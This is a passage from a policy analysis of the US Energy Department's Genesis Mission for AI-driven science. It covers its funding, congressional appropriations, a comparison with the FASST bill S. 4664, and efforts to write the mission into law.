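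Companies and universities joined through a Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members offer computing power, staff or access to AI models in exchange for access to the department's data and facilities. It grew from at least 24 organizations before the summit to about 70 in November. By then industry had committed $2.5 billion, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Much of this is not cash. Google, for example, committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Companies value such credits at their own prices, which may be well above what the credits cost them to provide.

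### The $1.2 billion request

In the budget for fiscal year 2027, the president requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Energy Department. The office would support the Genesis Mission and build more AI supercomputers. The budget included no request for Genesis by name.

The same budget proposed to cut the Office of Science by 15%. That office had about $8.4 billion in fiscal year 2026, so the cut would have been roughly $1.26 billion, very close to the amount requested for the new AI and quantum computing office. The request does not show that money would move from one office to the other, and the near match may be a coincidence. But the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* shows that the department's total budget would have grown by 11%, so the administration was choosing to spend less on its main science office while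 asking for a new one.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion for a separate office. The House bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, an increase of $125 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee. Genesis would have to share that money with everything else the office does. The bill's report sets aside $60 million for the Equinox and Lux supercomputers and includes a request for a briefing from the department on how much support it expects Genesis to need later, as AIP reported.

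The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November. According to Wilkinson, it recommends a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. This is slightly more than the $455 million that the Biden administration requested for the department's AI projects in fiscal year 2025, and about a fifth of the yearly sum in the introduced text of S. 4664. The ceiling limits how much the three offices may spend on the mission. It is not a funding increase, so some of the spending could replace other research.

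Congress had not agreed on a final bill by late November 2026. The department was operating at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

### New money and moved money

The only money Congress had clearly added for this work before fiscal year 2027 was the $265 million in the budget law. The first awards and the call for proposals total about $614 million. Even if the department had spent all $265 million on them, at least $349 million, or 57%, would have had to come from other sources. If the NNSA kept its $115 million for its own work, that share rises to about 76%.

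IFP identified two main sources for the rest. One was the department's regular annual appropriations, which had been funding other Office of Science efforts. The other was Laboratory Directed Research and Development, money each laboratory sets aside for research it chooses.

Some of this took no money away from anyone. Zhang noted that some of the awards in the first $320 million came from competitions the department opened in 2024, under President Biden. Those scientists would have received money for AI research anyway, and putting the Genesis name on their projects changed little. But when the department pays for a new competition out of its regular budget, it uses money that could have gone to a chemist who doesn't use AI.

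The $5 billion is harder to break down because the White House did not divide it by agency or separate new funds from old ones. The Energy Department's share was a little over $250 million for the research awards, according to AIP. The Defense Department said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal year 2026 and planned more than $1.3 billion after that, which Congress had not yet appropriated. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* described the announcement as part of an effort to reshape federal science spending by directing research money toward AI. That seems a fair reading, because a presidential announcement cannot by itself provide new money.

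Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, told Gil at the December 2025 hearing that she was enthusiastic about the Genesis Mission but that cuts elsewhere would damage it. She said the administration had ended billions of dollars in grants, "fired world-class scientists", and proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science for fiscal year 2026. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) made a similar point about the agencies leading the government's AI work. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that the goal of scientific leadership was hard to reconcile with four decades of falling public spending on research.

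In the autumn of 2026 the complaint became more specific, with reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), an interview published on 20 November, includes Gil's pushback on those reports. Three days later Wilkinson quoted him saying that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had spent months asking Congress for more. Both statements could be true, but a shortage of money does not settle whether the department took some of Genesis's funding from other research. The best evidence would be a list of any grants that were reduced or ended to fund Genesis, with the reasons.

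There is a reasonable case for moving the money. If Gil's figures for the speed of AI are even partly right, a dollar spent on these methods may produce more science than a dollar spent on older ones. His figures apply best to calculations, where a surrogate model can replace a slow simulation, and less well to an experiment that needs three months at an accelerator. IFP, which supports the mission, warned that AI will not speed up every field equally because some lack the data or instruments for it. It said the department should keep funding small, early research that nobody planned as part of a mission.

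Moving money of this kind is often legal. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an agency can generally decide how to divide a lump sum among the purposes Congress allowed. Congress can limit that discretion in the appropriation itself. The Senate's $467.8 million ceiling appears in the explanatory statement with the draft bill, and departments usually follow such statements even where they are not law.

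### The order beside the bill

The order and S. 4664 have much the same plan for data, computing and models, but differ a great deal on safety, staffing and Congress's role.

| Part | S. 4664 (reported text) | Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect, generate, secure and restrict training data, with no deadline | Choose first datasets and plan for more within 120 days |
| Computing | Buy computers and support testbeds | Identify available computers within 90 days; no order to buy any |
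| Models | "Best-in-class" foundation models within three years, and research on safety and alignment | Foundation models for particular fields, and AI agents; no safety research |
| Centers | At least eight, at national laboratories | None |
| Workforce | At least 500 new researchers | Fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, with no number |
| AI risk program | At least nine listed risks | None |
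| Yearly report | To Congress | To the president |

The order is better than the bill on some points. It sets early deadlines for particular tasks, so an outsider can see whether the department has met them. The order's phrase "domain-specific foundation models" is also a better description of what the laboratories wanted to build than the bill's definition, with its odd condition about danger. The order gives the secretary 240 days to review robotic laboratories, while the bill only called for the secretary to support them.

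The order directs the secretary to count the available computers, including those owned by companies, but not to buy any. The department still bought or borrowed computers, and the instruction to count suited the deals it was already making with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle.

The bill's centers have no direct counterpart. Argonne's consortium may do some of the same work, and its $30 million equals the yearly minimum for one center in the introduced text. But that text called for at least eight centers, each receiving at least that much a year for at least five years if Congress funded them. The 278 projects spread the money much more thinly. This gives more people a chance and makes it easier to stop work that fails, but a team with $1 million can't plan seven years ahead.

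The president's science adviser coordinates the order's training programs. They depend on existing laws and available funds, and could bring in more than 500 people or hardly any. Gil has said that the country needs more students who know both computing and a physical science, and he told the House committee that universities would be "a pillar" of the mission.

The AI risk program is the largest part of the bill with no counterpart in the order. The order also omits the alignment research that the bill would have required as part of building the models. One of the July 2026 challenges has agencies use AI to detect biological threats early, which is valuable but different from assessing whether an AI model could help someone create such a threat. Leaving out the risk program fits the administration's general approach, which gave the testing of commercial models to CAISI and had the Energy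 Department supply secure computers and experts when asked.

The reporting rules could matter almost as much. The secretary's first yearly report, due on 24 November 2026, goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget director. The order does not require the department to publish it or send it to Congress. Gil has been briefing members of both parties and giving them demonstrations, but he chooses what to show them. A yearly account of spending under S. 4664 would have helped settle the argument over diverted funds, because Congress could have compared programs from year to year.

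Some smaller parts of the bill went ahead in other forms. IFP notes that the challenges include using AI to speed up permits, which was the aim of section 5. The order does not mention the Office of Critical and Emerging Technology that section 8 would have protected, and the department has since begun creating its Office of AI and Quantum. A secretary can open an office without a new statute, but doing so guarantees little, as the vote on the $1.2 billion shows.

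### Attempts to write Genesis into law

Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act (H.R. 6360) on 2 December 2025, eight days after the president signed the order. The bill is meant to give the order "the force and effect of law", according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025). His office's *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence* presents it as a way to bring AI, scientific data and leading researchers into one system at the laboratories.

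A bill like this is quick to write, and it would stop a later president from canceling the mission by signing an order. It would also keep the order's gaps. The yearly report would still go to the president, there would still be no risk program, and every duty that depends on available money would still depend on it. The order includes the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. If that clause also became law, the secretary's duties could be harder to enforce than those in an ordinary statute.

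The order's wording would also cause problems in a statute. The order requires the secretary to update the challenges each year to fit "my Administration's" research priorities, so it would be unclear whether a Democratic president in 2029 had to follow President Trump's priorities or could substitute new ones. The deadlines, which run from November 2025, would all have passed. Congress could fix these problems by describing the program in its own words, as Manchin and Murkowski did for FASST.

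H.R. 6360 had two co-sponsors, both Republicans. It went to the House Science Committee, which had approved the House version of the FASST bill within a week in 2024, but PolicySoup's *GENESIS Act* (2025) lists no committee work on H.R. 6360.

Gil told Axios in June 2026 that the mission needed more money for research and a bipartisan statute codifying it if it was to last. He said he was having "very active discussions" in both chambers. In November he told Wilkinson that Genesis would take a decade and could not succeed on the scale he wanted unless Congress made it "their own". He has good reason to want Democratic support, because a decade is longer than two presidential terms.

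There appears to be no Senate bill to codify Genesis. The closest is the Homestake AI Act (S. 4991), which Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced on 15 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026) describes a pilot program in the Energy Department to collect and sequence the genomes of organisms from extreme or threatened places, so that AI can search them for possible treatments. The bill would give the department another dataset, but it would not write the platform, the challenges or the mission into law. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

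### What happened to the FASST name

Without a statute, FASST was easy to abandon. When President Trump revoked the Biden AI order in January 2025, he did not need to revoke FASST, because no law or order had established it under that name. The new administration could just stop using the name. IFP's account, written less than two years later, describes FASST in one sentence as an effort that never got beyond planning.

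Most of the plan continued after the FASST name was dropped. The laboratories still had their scientists, supercomputers and data, and the new administration also wanted AI for science. Argonne's consortium and the American Science Cloud recognizably continue the work on models and data that the workshop reports had called for. But Genesis omitted the testing of models for danger, which had been part of the FASST roadmap and a duty under the Biden order.

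Even if S. 4664 had become law, the new administration could in practice have dropped the name FASST, because a secretary can call a program anything in public and still carry out the duties Congress gave it. But the administration would have needed Congress's consent to drop those duties, including the AI risk program.

A president elected in 2028 could likewise revoke the Genesis order on the first day in office and keep, rename or close the platform. The department might still owe money under signed agreements, and the computers would still be at the laboratories. The 2021 AI program would remain in force, as would section 50404 and its instruction to organize the laboratories' data and start work on self-improving models. However, the department cannot make new commitments from the section's $150 million after 30 September 2026.
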